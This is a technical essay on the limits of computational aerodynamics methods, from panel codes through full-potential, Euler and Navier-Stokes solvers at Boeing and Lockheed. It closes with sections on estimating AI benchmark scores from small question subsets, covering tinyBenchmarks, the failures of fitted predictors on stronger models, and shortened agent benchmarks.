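The Prandtl-Glauert factor cannot correct a panel code's drag in two dimensions, because below Mach 1 linear theory gives zero drag for every section. With no friction, shocks or wingtips, the backward and forward pressure forces on the section cancel exactly, so the factor multiplies zero, as Sankar shows. A real code may still print a small drag, but that number comes from using a limited number of panels, and ranking sections by it would mean ranking them by numerical error.

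In a wind tunnel, the drag of a section starts to climb steeply at some Mach number, which engineers call drag rise. *Aerodynamic Characteristics of an 11-Percent-Thick Symmetrical Supercritical Airfoil* (Blackwell, NASA, 1969) describes the cause. Above the critical Mach number, the shock on a conventional section grows stronger, and drag increases with it. Eventually the shock is strong enough to separate the boundary layer from the surface, and drag rises abruptly.

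A supercritical section is shaped to delay the sharp increase in drag near the speed of sound. Blackwell tested one, intended for helicopter rotors, at Mach 0.30 to 0.85 and calculated its drag from pressure losses in the wake, about one chord length behind the model. Hicks and Collins, in *An Evaluation of Three Helicopter Rotor Sections*, measured an older section and two newer, thinner ones. The table gives the Mach number at which drag rises sharply in each report.

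| Section | Thickness, % of chord | Drag-rise Mach number | Source | Drag in linear theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NACA 0012, zero lift | 12 | about 0.70 | Blackwell, from older charts | 0 |
| Supercritical, zero lift | 11 | just above 0.82 | Blackwell | 0 |
| Older rotor section | 10 | 0.80 | Hicks and Collins | 0 |
| Newer rotor section | 9 | 0.825 | Hicks and Collins | 0 |
| Newer rotor section | 7.8 | 0.845 | Hicks and Collins | 0 |

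The two reports may define drag rise differently, so comparisons within each report are more reliable than comparisons between the two. The differences within each report are large enough to matter to a designer, and linear theory predicts none of them.

The drag-rise Mach number of 0.70 for the NACA 0012 is doubtful. Blackwell took it from charts for estimating rotor performance, and it is below the calculated critical Mach number of 0.74, even though a shock cannot add drag until the flow is supersonic somewhere. Wind-tunnel data on this section also vary in quality. McCroskey (1987), in *A critical assessment of wind tunnel results for the NACA 0012 airfoil*, reviewed results from more than 40 tunnels and found that no single experiment provided a complete set of reliable data. If the drag rise starts at 0.74 or later, the supercritical section's advantage at zero lift is about 0.08 or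 less, rather than the 0.12 Blackwell reports.

To work around the missing drag, a designer might rank sections by critical Mach number, which a panel code can estimate. Wind-tunnel data give this approach some support for conventional sections. Nitzberg and Crandall found that the drag-rise curves of several families of sections had essentially the same shape, and that changing the section mainly moved the Mach number at which the rise began. If that point follows the critical Mach number closely, the section with the higher critical value will usually have less shock drag. But Nitzberg and Crandall had no method for predicting drag from their results.

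The link between the two Mach numbers does not hold for supercritical sections. At Mach 0.82, part of the flow over Blackwell's section was supersonic, but neither the pressure measurements nor photographs of oil on the surface showed a shock. The section's large nose radius produces strong expansion waves near the front. These reflect from the edge of the supersonic pocket as compression waves, which slow the air gradually before it reaches the place where a strong shock would otherwise form. This happens inside the pocket, where the Prandtl-Glauert equation is of the wrong type. A panel code can therefore indicate that the flow has become supersonic, but not whether the pocket ends in a strong shock.

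Even the measured ranking depends on the operating condition. At the moderate lift that a helicopter blade needs in hover, Blackwell's section had a drag-rise Mach number only slightly higher than the NACA 0012's. The nose of Blackwell's section produced a much higher suction peak at an angle of attack, and a strong shock formed there as the Mach number increased. A designer would have to compare the sections at several combinations of lift and speed, using a method that includes shocks.

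A panel code does compute the drag due to lift for a complete wing, but this drag depends mainly on the wing's span and lift distribution, and much less on its thickness. Thicker wings can be lighter for the same strength and hold more fuel. A designer who relied on panel-code drag at Mach 0.8 would therefore see little aerodynamic reason not to thicken the wing, even if that produced a strong shock. Raj calls linear methods "woefully inadequate" for the transonic aircraft that designers were working on in the 1960s.

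### The upper end of the band

Linear theory fails in a band of speeds around Mach 1 and becomes useful again above it. We can see why from conservation of energy, which gives the air speed that equals the local speed of sound for any flight Mach number, even across a shock. The next table shows how much the local air speed must differ from the stream speed before part of the flow changes from subsonic to supersonic or the reverse.

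| Flight Mach number | Change in air speed that reaches the speed of sound |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 87% faster |
| 0.80 | 21% faster |
| 0.95 | 4% faster |
| 1.05 | 4% slower |
| 1.20 | 14% slower |
| 2.00 | 39% slower |
| 2.70 | 47% slower |

Near Mach 1, almost any wing changes the air's speed by 4% somewhere. At Mach 2.7, a slender aircraft slows very little of the air by the 47% needed to make it subsonic, so nearly all of the flow stays supersonic and the equation is of the right type almost everywhere. Boeing's comparison at Mach 2.7 showed that linear theory works again for slender shapes at such speeds. The theory also predicts some wave drag there, as in Erickson's wedge example.

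The upper end of the band, like the lower end, depends on the aircraft's shape. If each face of a sharp wedge makes an angle of 5° with the stream, the shock attaches to the front edge only above about Mach 1.24. If the angle is 10°, it attaches only above about Mach 1.42. At lower supersonic speeds, the shock stands ahead of the wedge, with a region of subsonic air behind it. On an unswept wing, a section with a rounded nose, such as the NACA 0012, has such a region at every supersonic speed, so linear theory is never fully valid around it.

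A supersonic transport passes through the band while accelerating to cruising speed. Most jet airliners cruise at about Mach 0.8 to 0.85, inside the band, so their designers need a method that works there.

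## Full-potential and Euler solvers and the limits of each

A program that keeps the nonlinear terms has to find the potential at every point of a mesh filling the air around the aircraft. For years such programs could not handle transonic flow, because the equation is elliptic where the flow is subsonic and hyperbolic where it is supersonic. Each type needs a different numerical method, and engineers do not know where the supersonic pocket ends until they have solved the equation.

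### Murman and Cole's scheme

In their 1970 calculation, Murman and Cole chose the method separately at each mesh point. A program on a mesh replaces derivatives with differences between neighbouring values. Let φ₀ be the potential at one point, φ₋₁ and φ₋₂ the values one and two points upstream, φ₊₁ the value one point downstream, and h the spacing. There are two simple approximations for φxx:

central difference: (φ₊₁ − 2φ₀ + φ₋₁) / h²
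upwind difference: (φ₀ − 2φ₋₁ + φ₋₂) / h².

The central difference uses a value from downstream, which suits subsonic flow. Pressure changes cannot travel upstream in supersonic flow, so the upwind difference uses only the point itself and points upstream of it. The program checks the sign of the coefficient of φxx at each point to choose between the two formulas.

Here is an invented row of five mesh points above a wing at Mach 0.85, with the coefficient from the transonic small-disturbance equation.

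| Point | Air speed compared with the stream | Coefficient of φxx | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% faster | 0.19 | Central |
| 2 | 12% faster | 0.07 | Central |
| 3 | 20% faster | −0.07 | Upwind |
| 4 | 25% faster | −0.16 | Upwind |
| 5 | 8% faster | 0.14 | Central |

The air speeds are unknown at the start, so the program begins with a guess. It computes the coefficients, solves the resulting equations for new potentials, and repeats this until the potentials stop changing. The supersonic pocket can grow or shrink as it does so. In the example, the pocket ends in a shock between points 4 and 5, and the user didn't have to specify that location.

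The upwind formula is less accurate than the central one, and its error acts like a little extra viscosity. This spreads each shock over a few mesh widths and helps exclude "expansion shocks", in which air jumps from subsonic to supersonic speed. Expansion shocks satisfy the potential equation but violate the second law of thermodynamics.

According to Vassberg (2013), in *A Brief History of FLO22*, only a small crowd heard Murman present the method in New York in January 1970. Aerodynamicists at the aircraft maker Grumman dismissed the paper because its example was a simple shape made of two circular arcs. But Antony Jameson, a Grumman engineer in the audience, pushed to study it.

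### Jameson's rotated scheme and the FLO codes

Murman and Cole's scheme treats the mesh's x-direction as the direction of the flow. This works for a thin section, but air turns sharply around a blunt nose and crosses the mesh lines at an angle over a swept wing. Jameson went back to the full-potential equation, (1 − m²)Φss + Φnn + Φtt = 0, in which s is the local flow direction. In two dimensions, if u and v are the components of the velocity along the mesh lines and q is the speed,

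Φss = (u²Φxx + 2uvΦxy + v²Φyy) / q²
Φnn = (v²Φxx − 2uvΦxy + u²Φyy) / q².

At a supersonic point, the rotated scheme uses upwind differences for every derivative in Φss and central differences for every derivative in Φnn. If the air moves along x, v = 0 and the differences are the same as Murman and Cole's. If it moves at 45° to the mesh, each derivative appears in both forms with equal weight. The mesh no longer has to follow the stream, so it can wrap around the nose of a wing and have more points where the flow changes fastest.

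Jameson and Jerry South published the scheme in July 1973. Jameson also tested it on a problem with a known answer. Without viscosity, only the component of the airflow perpendicular to an infinitely long wing affects the pressures, so a wing yawed by 45° at Mach 1 should behave like an unyawed one at Mach 0.707. Vassberg recounts that the two sets of results coincided, except that the yawed calculation smeared the shock more.

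The scheme went into a numbered series of programs called FLO. Jameson wrote FLO22, for swept wings, in early 1974, and David Caughey at Cornell got it running that November. The computer's memory was so small that the program held only three planes of the mesh at a time and kept the rest on disk. The first run at Douglas Aircraft, in April 1976, used about 150,000 mesh points and cost about $8,000 in computer time. Preston Henne of Douglas compared the results with wind-tunnel data. The pressures agreed well over the front of the wing, except near the root and tip, but the computed lift and the pressures over the rear third were too high. Henne still called the results very encouraging.

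Engineers soon relied heavily on the program. In 1977 one of them used it to modify a Learjet wing, removing a strong shock near the root and making room for 250 more gallons of fuel. The project skipped wind-tunnel tests and completed two rounds of design and flight testing in a month.

### Constant entropy and strong shocks

A full-potential solver restores the nonlinear terms, so it can model shocks, and it solves for only one unknown at each mesh point. It still omits viscosity and rotation and assumes constant entropy. Entropy measures how much of the air's energy can no longer do useful work, and a real shock always increases it.

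The full-potential solver replaces a real shock with a jump that conserves mass and energy at constant entropy. This is a good approximation for weak shocks because the entropy increase grows roughly with the cube of the shock's strength. Textbook formulas for air give the size of the error. The table shows the pressure increase across a shock as a fraction of the pressure ahead of it.

| Mach number ahead of the shock | Real pressure increase | Increase at constant entropy | Error |
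|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 25% | 26% | 4% too large |
| 1.3 | 81% | 92% | 14% too large |
| 1.5 | 146% | 185% | 27% too large |

Engineers traditionally accepted full-potential results if the Mach number ahead of the shock was below 1.3. *A Comparative Study of the Nonuniqueness Problem of the Potential Equation* (Salas, Jameson and Melnik, 1985) compared a full-potential solver with an Euler solver on a NACA 0012 airfoil at zero angle of attack. At a freestream Mach number of 0.82, the full-potential solver gave a drag coefficient of 0.0186 and the Euler solver 0.0190, a difference of 2%. At Mach 0.86, the values were 0.0854 and 0.0577, so the full-potential drag was 48% too high. The calculations included no friction and no lift, so nearly all of this drag came from shocks.

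The computed shocks are usually too strong and too far back on the wing. Because the error depends on shock strength, it does not cancel when a design with a weak shock is compared to one with a strong shock. It usually makes the computed difference between them too large, though the ranking may still be correct.

### Three answers to one problem

In 1981 John Steinhoff and Jameson computed the flow around a symmetrical section at zero angle of attack and Mach 0.832. The lift should be zero by symmetry, and their program did converge to a solution with zero lift. But it also converged to a solution with large positive lift and to its mirror image with large negative lift.

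They first had to rule out a programming or mesh error. All three solutions satisfied the mesh equations to the limit of the computer's precision. The solutions hardly changed as the mesh grew from 96 × 24 cells to 384 × 192, and they persisted with a different mesh layout and a different treatment of the trailing edge. Salas and colleagues found them in other full-potential programs too. This is strong evidence that the multiple solutions come from the equation itself.

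To trace all the solutions, Salas and colleagues specified the lift and had the program solve for the angle of attack, rather than the reverse. For a NACA 0012 airfoil at Mach 0.83, the curve of lift against angle folded back on itself near zero, so a slightly positive angle had three possible lift values. Two were large, one positive and one negative, and would require the lift to jump as the wing passed through zero angle. The third was small and negative, so tilting the wing up would push it down.

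Panel codes also have several possible solutions, and the Kutta condition selects the right one. A similar condition would not help here, because none of the three solutions is physically plausible. The Euler solver gave a single, ordinary lift curve at the same Mach number.

Salas and colleagues explain the difference with a nozzle that narrows and then widens. Air can go supersonic beyond the narrowest point and return to subsonic speed through a shock. Air loses some total pressure across a real shock, and loses more the further downstream the shock stands, so the outlet pressure determines the shock's position. Air loses no total pressure across a jump at constant entropy, so every position gives the same outlet pressure and the equation cannot determine where the shock goes. They believe the same weakness affects wings, though they offer this as a heuristic explanation, not a proof.

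Keeping the Mach number ahead of the shock below the usual limit of 1.3 does not rule out multiple solutions. A 6% thick section at Mach 0.879 is on the verge of them, as the 12% thick NACA 0012 is at Mach 0.82, even though the thinner section's shock is weaker than the limit allows. Salas and colleagues proposed a limit that depends on thickness. For sections of this family, the square of the Mach number ahead of the shock, minus 1, should stay below a value proportional to thickness to the power 2/3. A limit of 1.3 for the NACA 0012 then becomes about 1.2 for the thinner section.

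Salas and Gumbert, in *Breakdown of the Conservative Potential Equation*, looked for the problem more widely, making about 1,000 calculations on five sections at roughly 10 Mach numbers and 20 angles of attack each. The potential and Euler results agreed until shocks appeared. The potential lift then grew roughly exponentially with the angle of attack, and the lift curve eventually folded back for all five sections. Two of the five were supercritical sections whose design conditions produce no shock. The potential solver works well at those conditions, but each is an isolated point surrounded by flows with shocks, so an engineer who checked the solver only at the design point would have missed the breakdown.

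All of these results concern the conservative form of the equation, which conserves mass exactly across a shock. Salas and colleagues found no multiple solutions with an older, non-conservative program. That doesn't make the non-conservative form preferable, because the size of its shock jump is ambiguous.

Steinhoff and Jameson suggested that the multiple solutions might be connected with buffet, in which a shock moves back and forth and shakes the wing. *Multiple Solutions of Transonic Flow over NACA0012 Airfoil* later gave this some support. Its wind-tunnel tests and time-dependent Navier-Stokes calculations both show buffet in the narrow range of Mach numbers where potential methods give several answers. So although the potential equation's steady solutions are wrong in this range, the presence of more than one may indicate that the real flow is unsteady.

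The Euler equations can also have more than one solution. In 1991 Jameson reported airfoil sections, most of them with a nearly flat stretch of surface, for which this happens in narrow bands of speed and angle of attack.

### What Euler solvers add

An Euler solver allows rotational flow and computes shocks with the correct increase in entropy. In three dimensions it solves five linked equations, for mass, energy and the three components of momentum, while a full-potential solver solves one. The Euler solver also tends to converge more slowly. In the comparison at Mach 0.82, the full-potential solver converged to machine precision in 71 cycles, while the Euler solver ran for 2,000 cycles on a mesh with fewer cells and reached a much looser tolerance.

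Euler solvers compute some flows that a potential solver can represent only if the user describes them in advance. Wakes and the vortices that roll up from the sharp leading edge of a fighter's wing form without wake panels. Engine exhaust and the swirl behind a propeller also fit naturally into the equations. Tinoco's 1987 survey, *Transonic CFD Applications at Boeing*, describes an Euler study of an aircraft with two propellers at the tail, including the case of one failed engine at cruise. Boeing had no propeller simulators small and powerful enough to test that case in a wind tunnel. One solution with 600,000 mesh cells took about two hours on a Cray X-MP supercomputer.

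In purely subsonic flow, the full-potential solver could be more accurate than the Euler solver, even though it models less physics and needs less computation. The first version of the Euler solver that Salas and colleagues used underestimated lift by up to 10% in these flows. They found the error by comparing the results with the full-potential solver's, because the two sets of equations should agree there. The error came from how the program handled its damping terms, which keep the calculation stable, at the outer edge of the mesh. Fixing this reduced the error to about 1%. In their hardest subsonic case, the Euler solver still gave 26 counts of drag and the full-potential solver gave 1, where the correct frictionless answer is zero.

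Outside that regime, Euler solvers fail mainly because they omit viscosity. *Effectiveness of CFD for Aircraft Design* (Raj, 2024), a review by a former Lockheed Martin engineer, lists the consequences. Like panel codes, the solvers miss skin friction and separation from smooth surfaces. They also miss the way a strong shock thickens or separates the boundary layer, which moves the shock. Even vortices from a sharp edge can have the wrong strength or position if they cause smaller vortices near the surface.

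Because of these limits, the choice between full-potential and Euler solvers depends on the aircraft. In Raj's account, full-potential programs were little used in fighter design, where strong shocks and leading-edge vortices dominate, and Euler solvers largely replaced them in the 1980s. Lockheed's engineers ran an Euler solver nearly 370 times to predict the air loads on the F-22 fighter. An airliner at cruise has weaker shocks and mostly attached flow, so the effect of the boundary layer on the shock can matter more than the entropy change that full-potential solvers ignore. In that case, a full-potential solver with a boundary-layer program may do better than an Euler solver alone.

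### Boeing's main programs

Boeing's airliner division followed that second path. In the Boeing history by Johnson, Tinoco and Yu, panel codes dominated from 1973 to 1983 and full-potential solvers from 1983 to 1993. Euler solvers arrived late in that second period, and Navier-Stokes solvers followed from 1993. In practice the periods overlapped, and Boeing kept using the older programs alongside each new one.

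The main full-potential program was A488. According to a profile of Jameson by NAFEMS (2013), an association for engineering simulation, Boeing evaluated one of the FLO codes in 1978 and built it into A488. The program became the main computational tool for analysing the wings of the 757, 767 and 777. It combines a full-potential solver with a three-dimensional boundary-layer program, much as engineers did with panel codes, and rebuilds the mesh each time it thickens the wing. Where a shock meets the boundary layer, it uses a formula fitted to experiments.

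Tinoco compares A488 with tests of a commercial transport wing at Mach 0.70. The computed coefficient for drag from friction and the boundary layer's effect on pressure was 0.00868, less than 2 counts above the measured 0.00852. At Mach 0.84, where shocks added drag, Tinoco reports reasonable agreement along the span. Tinoco writes that A488 would "rival any Navier-Stokes solver for accuracy" in attached flow at a small fraction of the cost. This is a user's claim, and the survey gives no direct comparison to support it.

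Predicting the drag of a complete airliner was harder. Manufacturers care about improvements of less than 1%, and Tinoco says that no program of the time could predict total drag that accurately. In one comparison, Boeing's engineers shifted A488's whole curve of drag against lift to match the test at a single point, so they relied on the program only for how drag changed with lift.

Panel codes remained useful because they could handle shapes that the nonlinear programs could not. In 1987 engineers across Boeing were running A502, the company's version of PAN AIR, more than 2,000 times a year, about as often as A488. When Boeing added pods to the wingtips of the Navy's E-6A, only A502 could represent them in detail. Engineers used its estimate of where the air became supersonic to shape the pods so that this region stayed small. Boeing did not test the finished pods in a wind tunnel before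 flying them.

TRANAIR closed much of this gap, because it accepts the panels that engineers already prepared for A502. The panels can cut through the cells of its rectangular grid, and TRANAIR splits cells into eight wherever the shape needs more detail. On the nose of an airliner, A502 overpredicted both the pressure peak at the base of the windshield and the drop just above it, while TRANAIR matched the measurements closely. Boeing's engineers ran TRANAIR more than 15,000 times in 2002, nearly a decade into the Navier-Stokes period.

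Speed helps explain why old programs survive. Vassberg reports that in 2009 Boeing ran FLO22, with some later additions, on a wing and fuselage that NASA had designed as a common test case. The run took about 2 seconds on a desktop computer, while a Navier-Stokes solver took about 300,000 processor-seconds for the same lift at Mach 0.85.

| | FLO22 | Navier-Stokes solver |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh points | 1.27 million | 12.3 million |
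| Processor time | about 2 seconds | about 300,000 seconds |
| Drag coefficient | 0.02144 | 0.02507 |
| Pitching-moment coefficient | −0.149 | −0.113 |

FLO22's drag was 36 counts lower, a gap of 14%, and its nose-down moment was about a third larger. These differences are too large for an engineer to estimate fuel use from the drag or size a tail from the moment. Part of the gap may come from FLO22's simplified fuselage. Results for a single aircraft also cannot show whether the program ranks wings correctly, but at 2 seconds a run, an engineer could try 150,000 wings in the computing time of one Navier-Stokes solution.

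### The engine exhaust of the 777

Each engine on the 777 hangs close under the wing, and its exhaust changes the pressures on the wing's lower surface. Johnson and colleagues report that during the aircraft's development, TRANAIR calculations revealed a risk of harmful interference from the exhaust. They add that neither linear codes nor ordinary wind-tunnel tests would have shown it.

A panel code is unreliable here because the air between a large engine and a wing at cruise may be moving at close to the speed of sound. A wind tunnel test has a different problem. Most models carry hollow nacelles (engine housings) that air passes straight through, whereas a running engine expels its exhaust faster and at higher pressure. Tinoco adds that engineers had to shorten the housing around the engine's core to let the right amount of air through the hollow nacelle. In A488 calculations at Mach 0.80,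 both the shortened housing and the missing thrust changed the pressures under the wing.

For this question, the usual reference evaluation had less fidelity than the calculation. A wind-tunnel test with powered engines would have been a better reference, but it costs more, and engineers are more likely to pay for one when they already have signs of a problem. The evidence for the episode is also limited, because Johnson helped to develop TRANAIR, and the claim that other methods would have missed the risk is a judgement about tests that Boeing did not need to run.

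### Where Navier-Stokes solvers remain unreliable

Only a Navier-Stokes solver can predict where air will separate from a smooth wing, but it too relies on an approximation. Turbulent air contains eddies of very different sizes, and a mesh fine enough for the smallest ones would need far too many points. The usual solvers therefore compute the average flow. Averaging adds terms to the equations for the effect of the eddies, and engineers estimate these terms with a turbulence model. Such models range from simple formulas to several additional equations, all with constants fitted to experiments.

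Turbulence models generally work well in attached flow. Raj shows how they fail elsewhere with results for a tailless combat drone. Researchers ran the same program with several turbulence models. Above an angle of attack of about 15°, where the flow separates, the lift predictions disagreed with one another and with the wind-tunnel data. The pitching-moment predictions disagreed at every angle. The equations were otherwise the same in each run, so a designer with only one of these results would have had no warning that another reasonable model gave a different answer.

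The mesh can cause equally serious errors. In calculations of the unsteady air loads on the F-22's vertical fins, engineers first used a fairly coarse mesh to save time, and the computed pressure fluctuations were far too small. A finer mesh that resolved the fins' small rounded leading edges made the computed fluctuations agree with measurements. Raj points out that without wind-tunnel data it is nearly impossible to judge the quality of such solutions, and that aircraft projects rarely have time to study the effect of the mesh systematically.

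Raj doubts that averaged solvers will ever be fully dependable for separated flow, however good the turbulence models become. A 2014 NASA study similarly found that the solvers' limits confined their reliable use "to a small region of the flight envelope". Aircraft makers have accordingly relied on wind tunnels. Lockheed's F-22 went through more than 40,000 hours of wind-tunnel tests, and its later F-35 through more than 48,000.

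Two other methods need more computation but rely less on turbulence models. Large-eddy simulation computes the large eddies and approximates the small ones, and direct numerical simulation computes them all. In a comparison that Raj cites, on a small wing section at a Reynolds number of 60,000, direct simulation used 25 times as much processor time as large-eddy simulation. The Reynolds number compares the air's inertia with its viscosity, and at higher values the smallest eddies are finer. An airliner's wing has a Reynolds number of around 50 million. Raj cites an estimate by the turbulence researcher Philippe Spalart that direct simulation of such a wing will not be feasible until about 2080, even if computers keep improving at their historical rate. Raj considers large-eddy simulation the more promising option in the medium term.

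Engineers still treat the wind tunnel as the reference for most of these programs, though it also has errors. Models are much smaller than aircraft, so their Reynolds numbers are lower and their boundary layers behave differently. Tinoco describes how engineers can use A488 to decide where to roughen a model's surface so that the boundary layer at the shock resembles the one on the full-size aircraft. Models also bend under air loads. On an early 757 model at Mach 0.80, these loads twisted the tip of a solid steel wing by an estimated half a degree. A488's lift distribution agreed with the test only after engineers added that twist to the shape used in the calculation.

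## Testing AI models on fewer items

The simplest way to make an AI evaluation cheaper is to ask fewer questions. Many benchmarks consist of thousands of questions that a model answers one at a time. MMLU, for example, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. If a tester draws n questions at random and reports the share that the model gets right, the standard error of that estimate (the typical size of its error) is about

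√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the model's score on the full benchmark. For a model that gets half of the questions right, this is 7 points with 50 questions and 5 points with 100. The size of the full benchmark hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

Part of this error cancels when two models answer the same questions, much as shared errors cancel between similar aircraft. The gap between the models' scores depends only on the questions that exactly one of them gets right. If two models have similar scores but differ on 20% of questions, the standard error of the gap is √(0.2/100), or 4.5 points, with 100 shared questions. It would be 7 points if each model answered a separate random set of 100 questions. Noise would usually hide a real gap of 2 points even with shared questions, and reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 2,000 of them.

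### Using the results of earlier models

Researchers try to improve on a random sample by using older models' results. They first record which questions these source models answered correctly on the full test. They then choose a small set of questions and fit a predictor, a formula that estimates a model's full score from its results on that set. The fitting adjusts the formula to match the source models' known full scores as closely as possible. Finally, they run a new model, the target, on only the small set and apply the formula.

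One way to choose the questions is to group those that the same source models tended to get right, keep one question from each group, called an anchor point, and weight it by the size of the group. If an anchor point stands for 280 of MMLU's 14,000 questions, it counts for 2% of the estimated score. This works if the target's successes and failures follow the same pattern as the source models'. A model that has learned medicine but little law may get only some of a group's questions right, even if every earlier model tended to get them all right or all wrong.

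Item response theory is another approach, which exam designers developed for tests such as the SAT. It gives the probability that model l answers question i correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−αi·θl + βi)).

Here θl is the model's ability, βi is the question's difficulty, and αi measures how strongly success on that question depends on ability. If there are several kinds of ability, θ and α are lists of numbers, and αi·θl is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In the simplest case, with one kind of ability and α = 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. If its ability rises to 3, the chances rise to 95% and 73%.

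The source models' answers determine α and β for every question. The target's answers on the small set then determine its θ, and the formula gives its chance of answering each remaining question correctly. Adding these chances to the number it answered correctly on the small set gives an estimate of the full score.

*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber et al., 2024) used item response theory to choose questions and to predict scores. Its best method averages the item response formula's estimate with one from weighted anchor points, and gives the anchor-point estimate more weight when there are many anchor points or when the formula fits poorly. With 100 questions from each test, it estimated full scores to within about 2 points on average. On MMLU, the error stayed below 4 points for every model except one with an extremely low score.

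The team also tested the method on newer models by fitting it to the older three quarters of 395 models from a public leaderboard and predicting the scores of the newest quarter. The average error on MMLU was 1.9 points. But the newer models had all come out between 30 December and 18 January, so they were only slightly later models, not a new generation. In a harder test, the team predicted the scores of 40 models specialised in fields such as biology, finance or programming. Anchor points chosen from right and wrong answers alone became less accurate, while those chosen with item response theory were only slightly affected.

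Maia Polo and colleagues expected larger errors for models that fail easy questions but answer hard ones, and for models much more capable than the earlier ones. They recommended periodically updating the questions and the fitted values with data from newer models.

### Targets stronger than the sources

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested this concern in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models. Every method could use up to 50 of the target model's answers. They measured the average absolute difference between the estimated and true scores, and repeated each experiment 100 times.

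In the first test, a random 75% of the models served as sources and the rest as targets. A plain random sample of questions had an average error of 4.8 points, and the best method reduced this to 2.7. That method draws 10,000 random sets of questions, fits a regression to each, and keeps the set that works best on source models left out of the fit. A regression on a single random set had an error of 2.9 points, so searching through 10,000 sets reduced the error by only 0.2 points.

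They then used the weakest half of the models as sources and the top 30% as targets. The plain sample was about as accurate as before, with an error of 4.6 points, but the error of the previous best method rose to 12.8, and that method did worse than the plain sample on all 19 benchmarks. The table shows average errors in points for some of the methods.

| Method | Similar targets, 50 questions | Stronger targets, 50 questions | Stronger targets, 200 questions |
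|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression, best of 10,000 sets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Regression, one random set | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Weighted anchor points | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Item response theory with anchor points | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Bias-corrected random sample | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

These figures come from the June 2025 preprint of *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. The NeurIPS abstract contains the same conclusions but no error figures.

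With stronger targets, the tinyBenchmarks method, in the fifth row, lost much less accuracy than the regressions. It was almost as accurate as the plain sample at 50 questions, but fell further behind at 200. So only particular predictors produced the large errors, and item response theory, which tinyBenchmarks uses, mainly lost its advantage. The bias-corrected sample was the only method that still beat the plain sample on average, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It uses predictions only to adjust the average of a random sample, so a poor predictor causes little lasting bias. The improvement was modest, at 13% with 50 questions and 2% with 200.

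### Why a fitted predictor underestimates strong models

An invented example shows how a regression can go wrong. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are easy and half are hard, and no source model has answered a hard one correctly. A source model that gets 80% of the easy questions right then has a full score of 40%. A regression on these models will predict a full score equal to half the share of easy questions a model gets right, and will give the hard questions no weight because results on them never varied.

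Suppose a new model gets every easy question right and 60% of the hard ones. Its true score is 80%, and a random sample gives about 80% on average. The regression gives 50%, the highest score it can produce. More questions won't help, because the regression ignores every additional hard question. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, going from 50 to 200 questions cut the plain sample's error by more than half, but reduced the single-set regression's error only from 13.6 to 11.1 points.

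Real benchmarks are less extreme, since weak models get some hard questions right, if only by guessing. But the team used ridge regression, which penalises large weights and pulls predictions towards the source models' average. This makes estimates more stable for targets similar to the source models but increases the error for much stronger ones. Item response theory has an advantage with stronger targets because it can assign them a higher ability than any source model's. It then predicts a higher chance of success on hard questions too, though it still needs good estimates of how hard those questions are.

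The gap between the weakest half and the top 30% may be larger than the gap between one generation of models and the next. Developers can also usually include some of the latest models among their sources, which should make the errors smaller. In one of the team's experiments, on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, all the source models scored below 80% accuracy. The regression still beat a plain sample for targets that resembled the sources, but it became much less accurate as the targets' scores rose beyond that range.

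Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each target was to the source models, based on how often they were right and wrong on the same questions, beyond what chance would produce. For nearly all the methods that used source models, less similar targets tended to have larger errors. A new model with an ordinary score but unusual strengths and weaknesses could therefore be hard to predict too.

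The paper advises testers to consider using more random questions, and says that a plain random sample with twice as much data beats every other method. Its averages for similar models don't support such a strong claim. The plain sample had an error of 3.3 points with 100 questions, while the best regression had an error of 2.7 points with 50. But the advice is sensible for a new model that may be much stronger than its predecessors, because the accuracy of a plain sample doesn't depend on those earlier models.

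### Better predictors

Later research has improved the prediction step and reduced the data it needs. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found that existing methods improve greatly with kernel ridge regression, which can fit curved relationships. This agrees with the earlier finding that the predictor matters more than the choice of questions. But like less flexible methods, kernel ridge regression has no data on models stronger than the strongest source model.

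Most methods need source models that have all answered the same questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) instead compares models by the content of their stored responses, even if they answered different questions. The paper tests its method with few questions, including cases where the target model answers only one or eight. It proves that the method needs no more questions than methods that use only shared questions.

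Another way to save money is to skip whole benchmarks and predict a model's scores on them from other results. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) studies such predictions for 133 benchmarks and tries to estimate how reliable each prediction is from features of the benchmark and the model and from how much several predictors disagree. Comparing predictors resembles Erickson's advice to compute pressures with two formulas and compare the results. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because predictors fitted to the same old models can all make the same mistake about a new one.

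### Shortening tests of agents

Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks, but each costs much more to run, and the result also depends on the scaffold. Ndzomga studied eight of these benchmarks, with 45 to 307 tasks each, and proposed keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved.

The reason comes from item response theory, in which a task result carries information about an agent's ability in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of solving the task. This product is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 when p is 30% or 70%, and 0.05 when p is 5%. Tasks that nearly every agent solves or fails therefore do little to distinguish between agents. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven of the benchmarks. It did not work on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, because only four of its 65 tasks fell within the range.

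Ndzomga always chose the tasks without using the results of the agents being tested. The next table shows how well the subsets reproduced the full results. The columns marked "best" use the selection method that worked best on each benchmark, and the other column averages over all the selection methods.

| Test agents | ρ, best | ρ, average | R², best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time, any scaffold | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
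| One agent at a time, same scaffold as the sources | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Agents submitted later than the sources | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Agents with a scaffold not among the sources | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

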